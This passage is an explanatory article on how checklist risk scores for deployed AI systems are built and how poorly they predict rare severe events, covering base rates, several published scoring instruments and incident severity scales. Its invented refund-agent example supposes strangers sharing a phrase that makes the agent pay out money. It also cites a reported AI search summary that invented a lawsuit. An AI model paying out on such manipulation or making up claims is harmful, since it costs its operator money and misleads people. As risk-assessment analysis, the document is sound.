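# Checklist risk scores for deployed AI systems and how well they predict rare severe events

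## Risk scores and the base-rate problem

A checklist risk score is a number or band calculated by a stated rule from answers to a fixed list of questions about a system. Psychologists and courts have long scored people this way. Organisations that run AI systems now score them in a similar way, usually to decide which systems need a closer look or stronger safeguards. The questions, or items, tend to cover what the system can do without a person's approval, what data it handles and which safeguards it has.

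Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of customer messages. The agent looks up orders, answers complaints and issues refunds. This is one deployment, meaning one AI system used by one organisation for one purpose. If the retailer also used the same model to answer staff questions about holiday pay, that would be a second deployment with its own score. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scores AI agents on six inputs that suit this case well. The table below uses those six headings, with invented answers and an invented scale of 0 to 3 points.

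| Item | Answer for the refund agent | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Issues refunds up to $200 alone; a person approves larger ones | 2 |
| Most powerful tool | Moves money | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | Names, addresses, order histories | 2 |
| Exposure to outsiders | Anyone can write to it | 3 |
| Memory | Keeps notes on each customer for a year | 2 |
| Weak safeguards | Full logs, but no emergency stop | 1 |
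| **Total** | | **13 of 18** |

If the retailer flags every deployment with 13 points or more as "high risk", it flags this one. If it then makes a person approve every refund, the autonomy item drops to 0, the total falls to 11 and the retailer removes the flag. The change may well make the agent safer, but the point total cannot show how much less likely a disaster has become.

### Three uses of the same number

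The retailer could use "13 out of 18" to mean only that the agent has certain features and lacks certain controls. The score would then be a record of compliance. *Frontier safety frameworks*, the policies in which AI companies describe how they will manage dangerous capabilities, get grades of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them against weighted criteria. One company received 0% for how precisely it defined its risk-modelling method, because its policy included a table for scoring hazards but didn't explain how the company arrived at the scores. Anyone can check that grade by rereading the policy, and later accidents, or their absence, wouldn't make it wrong.

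A security team with time for fifty reviews can also use a score to decide which agents to review first. Dutta and Moharir offer their score mainly to sort agents and show reviewers what drives the risk, without replacing expert review.

The retailer may instead mean that agents with 13 points later have severe events more often than agents with 5. A severe event is a failure whose harm exceeds a threshold fixed before anyone tests the score. For the refund agent, it might be the loss of a million dollars over a weekend because strangers shared a phrase that reliably gets money out of it. Measuring predictive validity, which is how well scores recorded beforehand agree with what later happens, tests only this claim.

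A team that uses scores to order its reviews can easily start treating them as predictions. It may have good reasons to review high scorers first that don't depend on probability, such as more money at stake or faults that are easier to fix. But if it reviews them first because it thinks they are more likely to fail, it is making a predictive claim and needs evidence for it. Even good evidence that the scores predict failure would not show that they improve decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in criminal courts, treats three questions separately, namely how accurate a tool is, whether it outperforms an unaided judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. An accurate tool can still change nothing if judges routinely disregard it.

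### Where the weights come from

In an expert-weighted checklist, a specialist or committee draws on experience and argument to decide how many points each feature is worth, such as 3 points for moving money. Many AI risk scores work this way. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, multiplies a base rating by 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5 for features such as how hard an action is to reverse. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the owner of a business line assigns an impact value from 1 to 10, and a risk officer countersigns it. These numbers may be sensible, but they are still opinions about how much each feature matters.

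To set the weights in an actuarial score, its builders collect past cases, record which ones ended badly, and estimate how strongly each factor was associated with a bad outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, has nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its builders appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, which measures how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the results to whole points so that staff could add them up. In violence risk assessment, a total score represents the rate of violence among people in the reference sample, according to an introduction to the subject from Palo Alto University.

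Researchers use the word "actuarial" loosely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi extend it to tools whose formula researchers specified from theory or earlier studies. The narrow sense, in which the weights are fitted to outcomes, is more useful for judging predictions, because fitted weights have been compared with data at least once and an expert's weights may never have been. A checklist with fitted weights looks the same on paper as one with expert weights. Both are mechanical in the sense that Grove and Meehl (1996) use in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*: once the answers are in, a formula produces the result and nobody's impression of the case can alter it.

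Structured professional judgment leaves room for that impression. The assessor works through a fixed list of items, as with a checklist, but then decides the final rating personally. A reviewer might rate the refund agent "high" at only 9 points because she knows that someone stole the retailer's order database last month and no item covers it. Forensic psychologists have argued for decades over whether this freedom helps. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes both sides of the debate. Supporters of actuarial tools hold that statistics outperform clinicians, while their opponents answer that disciplined judgment is equally accurate and more useful for managing the risk. Studies of structured-judgment tools often leave out the assessor's final rating, as *Association between Structured Professional Judgment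 Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* points out. Studies that only add up the items test the tool as a checklist and leave the assessor's judgment untested.

### Ten thousand deployments

No matter who chose the weights, evaluators test a score's predictions by scoring deployments and later counting how many had a severe event. In an example with invented figures, they score 10,000 deployments at the start of a year and follow them until its end. Twenty have a severe event, so the base rate, the share of deployments that have one in the period, is 0.2%.

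| | Severe event | No severe event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 998 | 1,010 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,982 | 8,990 |
| **Total** | **20** | **9,980** | **10,000** |

Test developers usually report two figures, each calculated from one column of the table. Sensitivity, the share of deployments with an event that were flagged, is 60% (12 of 20). Specificity, the share of deployments without an event that were not flagged, is 90% (8,982 of 9,980).

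But the retailer knows only that its agent has a flag, not which column it is in, so it needs to read across the top row. Of 1,010 flagged deployments, 12 had an event. That share, the positive predictive value, is 1.2%, so almost 99% of the flags are false alarms.

The score is still informative. Of the 8,990 unflagged deployments, 8 (0.09%) had an event, so flagged deployments were about 13 times as likely to have one. This higher risk is consistent with flags being wrong 99% of the time, and both figures are accurate descriptions of the same table.

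People persistently confuse a test's sensitivity with the probability that a positive result is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. With 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and cancer in 1% of the women screened, only about 7% of women with one positive mammogram have cancer, yet physicians asked for that probability often give the sensitivity. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) notes that this error is harder to make with counts than with percentages, which is a good reason to draw the table before quoting any rate from it.

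*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) suggests that developers report sensitivity and specificity, even though users need something else, partly because researchers can easily estimate both from cases they collect after the fact. Researchers studying AI could be tempted to do the same. A researcher could gather the 20 deployments that had severe events, pick 200 uneventful ones for comparison, and score them all. The score would flag 12 of the 20 and about 20 of the 200, which gives the right sensitivity and specificity. But 12 of those 32 flags (37.5%) would be correct, compared with 1.2% in the full population. The sample's figure is so much higher because the researcher collected only ten uneventful deployments for every one with a severe event.

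### Meehl and Rosen's argument

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made the general case in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), which dealt with tests that clinicians used to classify patients. They wrote that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone. They added that reports of new tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

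Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, restated the argument with two examples. One test detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a hospital where one patient in ten has brain damage. In every 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 with damage and 135 of the 900 without, so a positive result is more often wrong than right. Another test detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, again with a base rate of 10%. A clinician who uses it on 1,000 patients makes 150 mistakes, compared with 100 if they ignore the test and call nobody psychotic.

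By that standard, the invented AI score fails badly. It makes 1,006 errors (998 false alarms and 8 misses), while never flagging anything would make 20 and be right 99.8% of the time.

The mathematics is one line of Bayes' theorem. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $q$ for the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. Then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

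The effect of a flag is easier to see in odds. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of a severe event are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, $s/q$, which here is 0.60/0.10 = 6. The odds after a flag are therefore 6 to 499, the same as the 12 to 998 in the table. A factor of six is fairly strong evidence, but a severe event is still unlikely after a flag because the initial odds were so low.

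A ratio of 6 is also a fair choice, because it is at the top of the range for the tools US courts use to predict violence. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, estimates that these tools reach ratios of about 2 to 6 at the cut-offs where they operate. He also observes that AUC, a common measure of how well a score ranks cases, stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, so a reader who sees only the AUC cannot detect the base-rate problem.

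The next table keeps sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 90% and varies only the base rate. It uses 100,000 deployments this time so that the counts are whole numbers.

| Base rate | Events | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio needed for half of flags to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 9,800 | 10.9% | 49 |
| 0.2% | 200 | 120 | 9,980 | 1.2% | 499 |
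| 0.02% | 20 | 12 | 9,998 | 0.12% | 4,999 |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because nearly every deployment is uneventful in all three rows, while the number of true flags falls with the base rate. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes that as the usual working assumption for a given test. It could fail if a score is applied to a very different mix of systems.

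The last column shows how much the checklist would have to improve. At the 0.2% base rate, a score that still caught 12 of the 20 events could raise only 12 false alarms in 10,000 deployments, down from 998, if half its flags were to be correct. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.9%.

Vanderplas and Vanderplas argue in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors* that only predictors relying on a single index grossly overpredict. In their example, a rule combining three variables identifies 70% of the true cases with no false alarms, at a base rate of 100 in 100,000. This is consistent with Meehl and Rosen, since without false alarms every case the rule flags is a true one. But it is hard to show that the false-alarm rate is really zero. If such a rule raised no false alarms in a trial of 1,000 uneventful cases, the true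 rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Across 100,000 cases, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms against 70 hits, for a positive predictive value of 19%. Combining items may well help, but showing that it does requires a great many uneventful cases as well as some in which the event occurred.

### When a weak flag is worth acting on

Meehl and Rosen's standard gives every error equal weight, which is usually wrong for severe events. Meehl acknowledged this in a footnote, where he wrote that a user who would accept many errors of one kind to avoid one of the other can put that ratio into the inequality. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, likewise argues that predictive values need not always be high in screening.

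How high they need to be depends on what follows a flag. Pollanen divides one by the positive predictive value to get the number of defendants a court must detain to prevent one violent offence. The same calculation for the invented AI score gives one severe event for every 84 flagged deployments and one for every 1,124 unflagged deployments. Suppose that a severe event costs $1 million and that some precaution always prevents it. The precaution is then worth up to about $11,900 for a flagged deployment and about $890 for an unflagged one. Reading an agent's logs for an hour costs less than $890, so it is worth doing for all 10,000 deployments, and the score isn't needed. Taking a profitable agent offline for a month might cost $20,000, which is too much even for a flagged deployment. The score is useful when the cost of a precaution falls between the two limits, as with a $5,000 security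 test. If the precaution works only half the time, both limits fall by half.

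## How current scores for AI systems are calculated

The refund agent's score of 13 out of 18 is the sum of six answers. Published instruments ask many more questions, but they differ most in how they turn the answers into a score. Canada's government adds points. A security group raises the severity score of a software flaw towards a maximum of 10. Two independent researchers multiply three ratings, and an academic team takes a weighted average after applying a nonlinear function to one component. These rules determine how much a safeguard or an additional danger can change the score.

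### Adding points

Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. In May 2026 it had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
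| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The tool deducts 15% from a department's raw impact score only if the department's mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points.

The tool converts the result to a percentage and assigns one of four levels: Level I (up to 25%, little to no impact), Level II (26% to 50%, moderate), Level III (51% to 75%, high) or Level IV (76% and above, very high). The deduction rarely changes the level. A project with all 169 risk points and perfect mitigation would still score 85% of the maximum and stay in Level IV. Only a Level IV project that starts below about 88% can drop to Level III.

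Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show the calculation for a real system. The department generates about 300,000 recalculations of Employment Insurance claims a year, and it trained a model to predict whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it alone. It planned to close the "no change" cases so that its officers could work on the others. These answers earned points:

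| Area | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Without the system, the service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2); reversible effects (1); brief effects (1); "little to no impact" in five areas (1 each) | 9 |
| Data | Personal information (4), which affects decisions about the same people (2); several data sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); security class, control and collection of the data (4) | 18 |
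| **Raw impact score** | | **30** |

The mitigation score was 29, too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the project in Level I. The department used an older version of the tool. In the current version, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum. A Level I project needs no peer review, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department must still publish an explanation of how the system works.

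The most useful facts about this system earned no points because the department gave them in free-text boxes, which aren't scored. It reported the yearly volume of claims and wrote that the model is right about "no change" claims 90% of the time, and that the worst error is to close a claim that should have paid more. The scored question beside these boxes is how much the decisions affect people's economic interests. The answer "little to no impact" earns one point whether the model is wrong 1% of the time or 30%.

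Two of the scored answers also contradict each other. The project received four risk points for linking to other IT systems and a mitigation point for using its information in a closed system with no connection to any other. Correcting either answer would leave the project in Level I, but adding up points does not detect such contradictions.

The Government of Canada developed its tool from best practices and consultation, and weights each question by the risk it adds or reduces. A project with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and zero elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II. No real project would score this way, but the example shows how much a high score depends on the other questions, including those about data. The government also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for a mitigation question, because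 the project gets no credit, but for a risk question it scores an unknown risk as if it were low.

### Raising the severity of a flaw

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, scores individual flaws in AI agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

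An assessor starts with the flaw's severity under CVSS, an existing standard for ordinary software, and then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table paraphrases what 0 and 1 mean for each factor and includes invented scores for the refund agent.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
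| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive its tools and plans | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Varies widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Full trace of every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
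| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **5** |

With $B$ for the CVSS score, $F$ for the sum of the factors, $T$ for a threat multiplier and $M$ for a mitigation factor, the full equation is

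$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M.$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, $T$ is 0.97 and $M$ is 1.

Suppose the refund agent's flaw is that a certain phrase reliably makes it pay out money, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 6, which is 4 points below the maximum. For the agent's features, AIVSS adds 5/10 × 0.97 of those 4 points, or 1.94, which brings the score to 7.9 after rounding. AIVSS rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "High". With partial safeguards, the score would be 6.6, or "Medium".

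OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a force multiplier. In its example, a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. But the equation adds less to the scores of severe flaws than to those of mild ones, because severe flaws start closer to the maximum of 10. A full point on any factor adds about 0.77 to a flaw that starts at 2.1 and about 0.06 to one that starts at 9.4.

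OWASP's ten worked examples show the effect. Their CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three flaws in the Critical band (9.0 and above), three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. The flaw that started at 2.1 lets an attacker gradually shift an assistant's goals. Its factor sum of 6.5 adds 4.98, for a final score of 7.1. In such cases OWASP reasonably advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. Taken literally, though, the equation would give the same agent 6.3 for a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.

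The ten examples all assume weak safeguards and very capable agents, so high scores are expected. Strong safeguards cap the score at 6.7, so even the worst flaw in the most capable agent is rated only Medium. Partial safeguards cap it at 8.3. A flaw can therefore be rated Critical only if the assessor judges the safeguards weak or absent.

OWASP warns users not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. It also tells them to treat scores within a band as equal. This guidance complicates any test of whether the scores predict severe events, because a deployment may have a dozen flaws and an evaluator would have to combine their scores into one. Taking the highest score would be simple, but a deployment with one Critical flaw would then tie with one that had ten.

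### Multiplying likelihood, impact and controls

Many companies rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that these ratings are mostly guesses by people who face deadlines and have a reason to be optimistic. They propose replacing some of the guesswork with 64 observable factors in seven categories. For example, an assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the use is new, and how often bias incidents have happened before, rather than estimating directly how likely one is.

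Their suggested formula is

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Likelihood} \times \text{Impact} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{Control effectiveness}}{5}\right),$$

with all three ratings from 1 to 5. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one level for each relevant factor. In their example, a system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable has three impact factors for data exposure, so its impact is at least 4.

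Suppose the risk for the refund agent is that strangers trick it into paying them. An assessor finds two likelihood factors and three impact factors, which give a likelihood rating of 3 and an impact rating of 4. If the controls are rated 3, the multiplier is 0.4 and the risk score is 3 × 4 × 0.4 = 4.8. Controls rated 4 would halve the score to 2.4.

A control rating of 5 makes the last term zero, so the risk score is zero whatever the other two ratings are. A near-certain catastrophe with top-rated controls scores 0, while a trivial, unlikely problem with the worst controls scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A team that started with the highest scores would deal with the trivial problem first. Dividing by 6 instead of 5 would prevent this, because at least a sixth of the risk would always remain. The flaw is worse because the 64 factors break down likelihood and impact but not control effectiveness,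 so the rating that can reduce the score to zero still depends on someone's judgement.

Under the rule of thumb, the rating reaches its maximum of 5 at four impact factors, so a system with four factors gets the same rating as one with eight. The rule isn't meant to be rigid, and assessors can give a factor partial weight, but no rating can exceed 5.

They also accept that likelihood and impact factors overlap a little, and say that this hardly matters in an additive method. But the method adds only when it counts factors, and then multiplies the likelihood and impact ratings. If one fact about a system raises both ratings from 3 to 4, their product rises from 9 to 16, an increase of 78%.

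### A weighted sum with a curve

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score types of failure in a given setting. They sort incidents into 29 groups, such as leaks of personal data, and rate each group's likelihood $L$ from how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They rate its impact $I$ from the kind of harm and who suffers it. They then convert the product with a curve:

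$$U = 1 - e^{-k(L \times I)}.$$

Their published figures follow from $k = 3$ and a product divided by its maximum of 25. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{CORTEX} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R.$$

The other letters are modifiers between 0 and 1 that represent the sensitivity of the setting ($C$), the level of governance ($G$), technical exposure ($T$), exposure to the public and other outside conditions ($E$), and the risk left after safeguards ($R$).

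In the main example, a general-purpose assistant that anyone can use, the five modifiers are 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Their weighted sum adds 0.4375 to the score for every type of failure, so the 29 scores differ only because of the curve, which has a weight of 0.35.

| $L \times I$ | Type of failure | $U$ | Rise in $U$ from the row above | CORTEX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abuse of feedback loops | 0.000 | | 0.438 |
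| 5 | Reinforcement misalignment | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| 10 | Tampering with supplied models | 0.699 | 0.248 | 0.682 |
| 15 | Misuse for surveillance | 0.834 | 0.135 | 0.730 |
| 20 | Prompt injection | 0.909 | 0.075 | 0.756 |
| 25 | Discriminatory outcomes | 0.950 | 0.041 | 0.770 |

In the table, the first five points of likelihood × impact raise $U$ by 0.451 and the last five by 0.041, about a tenth as much. But Muhammad and colleagues write that combinations of high likelihood and high impact "escalate disproportionately" in the score. They recommend a higher $k$ to amplify severe combinations further, but at $k = 5$ the last five points add only about 0.012. Squaring the product would produce the escalation they describe, with the first five points adding 0.04 and the last five adding 0.36.

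The curve could still suit a cautious organisation that wants to look at every risk beyond the trivial, because it gives middling risks high scores. A product of 12, just under half the maximum, gets a $U$ of 0.763. But the curve would be a poor way to tell a serious failure from a disastrous one.

CORTEX has five bands, from Minimal (below 0.30) to Critical (0.85 and above). For the general-purpose assistant, scores run only from 0.438 to 0.770, so no failure can be rated Minimal or Critical. Of the 29 failure types, 14 are High, 13 are Moderate and two are Low. A medical diagnostic assistant has higher default modifiers, which add 0.5625, so a product of 15 is enough for Critical. It makes sense for scores to depend on the setting, but the modifier $G$ oddly rises with stricter oversight. Its suggested values are higher for a company with externally audited AI processes than for one whose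 processes are only documented, so introducing audits could raise a company's risk score.

The likelihood ratings are the only part of the four instruments based on counts of past failures, and they are hard to reproduce. The authors say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts they list add up to 624. They also say that groups in the top quarter by frequency get a likelihood of 5, which should be about seven groups, but only three have that rating.

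A final step runs the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different inputs. The score for discriminatory outcomes, for example, has a median of 0.769 and a standard deviation of 0.011. The standard deviation measures how much the score changes when the inputs vary by assumed amounts, and it cannot be used to estimate how often the failure happens. The spread assumed for the five modifiers would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.010.

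### How much safeguards count

All four instruments lower the score when safeguards are better, but the size of the reduction differs greatly between them. The CORTEX figure below is for discriminatory outcomes in the general-purpose assistant when $R$ falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the ends of its default range.

| Instrument | Unit it scores | Largest cut for safeguards | Source of the weights | Test against later events |
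|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | A project | 15% | Best practices and consultation | Official guidance mentions none |
| AIVSS v0.8 | A flaw in an agent | 33% | Equal weights for factors; mitigation floor set by consensus | Calibration still to come |
| Murphy and Matthews | A risk in one use of AI | 100% | Equal steps for factors, plus expert judgement | Authors call for validation |
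| CORTEX | A type of failure in a setting | About 6% | Authors' default weights | Simulations only |

If the retailer improved the refund agent's safeguards from the worst rating to the best, its risk score could fall to zero under one method and would barely change under another. Some of this difference is deliberate, since Canada's tool mainly measures what is at stake. But nobody has fitted any of these weights to outcomes, so there is no evidence about which reduction is most accurate. OWASP describes its 33% limit as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

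### Errors from multiplying ranks

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, impact along the other, and a band or number in each cell. The 64-factor formula and the first step of CORTEX both use a numerical one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that matrices give the same rating to very different risks, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can do worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large.

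The first two errors are easy to reproduce. Suppose a likelihood score of 2 means a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood score of 3 means 1% to 10%, and an impact score of 4 means a loss of $1 million to $10 million.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | $1.1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $12,100 |
| B | 0.9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $81,000 |
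| C | 9% | $9 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $810,000 |

A and C get the same score, although C costs 67 times as much on average. B scores lower than A but costs almost seven times as much. Finer bands would reduce these errors, but assessors would then have to place each risk more precisely.

The third error occurs only when the risks follow a certain pattern. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split both probability and severity at 0.5, with severity measured as a share of the largest possible loss. If probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk, the more likely failures are the milder ones. The matrix rates a risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 as medium because one value is high, but its expected loss is 0.035. It rates a risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 as low because both values are low, but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large.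 Under this pattern, every low-rated risk has an expected loss at least as large as every medium-rated one, so an organisation would do better to choose between them at random than to follow the ratings.

Failures of AI systems may well follow a milder version of the pattern, with many small errors and a few disasters. Multiplying ranks also gives a common nuisance and a rare disaster the same score, since 5 × 1 and 1 × 5 are both 5. CORTEX assigns a likelihood of 0 to both the abuse of feedback loops, which has three recorded incidents, and misplaced trust caused by an interface, which has two. Their impacts are 4 and 2, but both score 0.438 because the impact is multiplied by zero. This is a serious fault for anyone worried about rare severe events, because a type of failure that has hardly happened yet gets the lowest score available, however bad it would be.

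### Setting priorities without predicting

An assessor could avoid these errors by multiplying an estimated probability by an estimated loss, but Murphy and Matthews doubt that anyone can supply the probability. They argue that AI changes so fast that likelihoods from past data soon go out of date, and that its failures are hard to foresee. In their view, people can still identify the conditions that leave a system vulnerable and decide which of them matter enough to act on. Murphy and Matthews compare this to nuclear safety, where engineers build several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes a catastrophe.

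This approach has practical advantages. An executive can check a claim that a system handles medical records, but has little way to check a rating of "likelihood 4". Security staff, data scientists and lawyers can each answer the questions they know about. After an incident, reviewers can find the answer that was wrong. Murphy and Matthews also argue that splitting a large question into small ones makes people's judgements more accurate, though the research they cite comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

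Canada's assessment fits the defence best. Many of its questions are about the stakes, such as whether a decision is reversible and whose data the system uses, and the government uses the answers to decide which duties apply. A department can justify a peer review by saying that a wrong decision would badly hurt someone, even if it doesn't know how often the system will be wrong.

The defence is weaker for Murphy and Matthews's own score, because likelihood is one of its three ratings. They define likelihood factors as conditions that make something more likely to go wrong, including model complexity. A team that reviews complex models first for that reason needs evidence that they fail more often, even if it calls complexity a "vulnerability" and never states a probability. A security team that uses AIVSS to decide which flaws to fix first, as OWASP recommends, needs the same kind of evidence.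 OWASP is also working on decision trees to use alongside the score that would recommend an action based on the facts about a flaw.

Murphy and Matthews say their framework still needs to be tested in different kinds of organisation to find out whether it reduces incidents and improves decisions. They also suggest that organisations compare past assessments with outcomes and refine their methods. That comparison would test how well the score predicts outcomes, whether or not it was designed to predict them. An organisation can only do this if it keeps the original ratings for every system, including those where nothing went wrong.

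## Defining and counting severe events

An organisation that has kept its old scores can test them only if it also knows which deployments later had a severe event. Two evaluators could count different numbers of events in the same year of logs unless they first agree on how much harm makes an event severe, what period to cover, when harm counts as caused by the AI system, and who decides. This applies even to the refund agent, although the retailer can check whether a million dollars left its account.

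An evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the score look best. The period needs a rule for harm that starts in one year and is discovered in the next, and for harm that continues for a long time. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merges three public collections into 1,901 incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident. It counts later investigations, lawsuits and fines as part of that incident, so a six-week fraud and the court case that follows are one incident.

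The causal link is harder to establish. The insurer Allianz Commercial sorts AI losses into four categories, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). The examples here are invented.

| Category | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Direct: AI is the main cause | The agent pays strangers who use a certain phrase |
| Related: AI matters, but the loss comes from wider business or legal problems | Shareholders sue because executives exaggerated what the agent could do |
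| Accelerated: AI helps someone do harm | Fraudsters use their own AI to write thousands of convincing complaints |
| Dependency: AI fails to be there | The agent goes offline, no staff can replace it, and sales collapse |

A checklist about the agent's autonomy and tools has some chance of predicting a direct loss but almost no chance of predicting a shareholder lawsuit. The score will therefore probably look like a worse predictor if the evaluator counts all four categories of event than if she counts only direct losses. Either choice is defensible if she makes it in advance.

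The people who classify the losses should not know the risk scores, because a risk team that rated an agent "high" in January may be quicker to blame it for a loss in June.

### One case on a five-point scale

MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published a severity scale with five levels for each of ten kinds of harm, which it gave to experts in a survey. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale with the same five levels and three more kinds of harm, including psychological harm. These are the survey version's thresholds for three of the ten:

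| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | At most minor injuries | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Worse injuries, no deaths | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | More than 1 million people |
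| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | More than 1 million deaths | Global loss of privacy |

The engineering firm Arup lost about £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the loss at $25.6 million, which is Level 3 for financial loss. Physical harm is Level 1 because nobody was reported hurt. The experts were instructed to use the highest level that applies, so the case is Level 3, or "Substantial". An evaluator who counts only events at Level 4 and above would leave it out, since the loss would have had to be about four times as large to reach Level 4.

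Even with a lower threshold, the loss might not count against any score that Arup had given its own systems, because the criminals were the ones using AI. They had no reason to complete a risk checklist for the system they used.

An event's severity level can depend on which evidence the evaluator accepts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google, alleging that its AI-written search summaries included a made-up state lawsuit against the company. In its complaint, Wolf River alleges $25 million in lost sales, which is Level 3, but it is seeking more than $110 million, which is Level 4. An evaluator needs a rule for whether to use the amount sought, the alleged loss or only the amount a court accepts.

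The scale has a gap between Levels 4 and 5, where a $50 billion loss would fall. Taking the highest level also means that one death and a $2 million loss count as equally severe, although Mylius (2025) writes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels of the tracker's scale are not meant to be equivalent across kinds of harm.

Moving the severity threshold can change the event count severalfold. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists severity ratings that pairs of human annotators gave 99 incidents on an older scale: 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear.

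| Threshold | Events | Events if every unclear case also qualifies |
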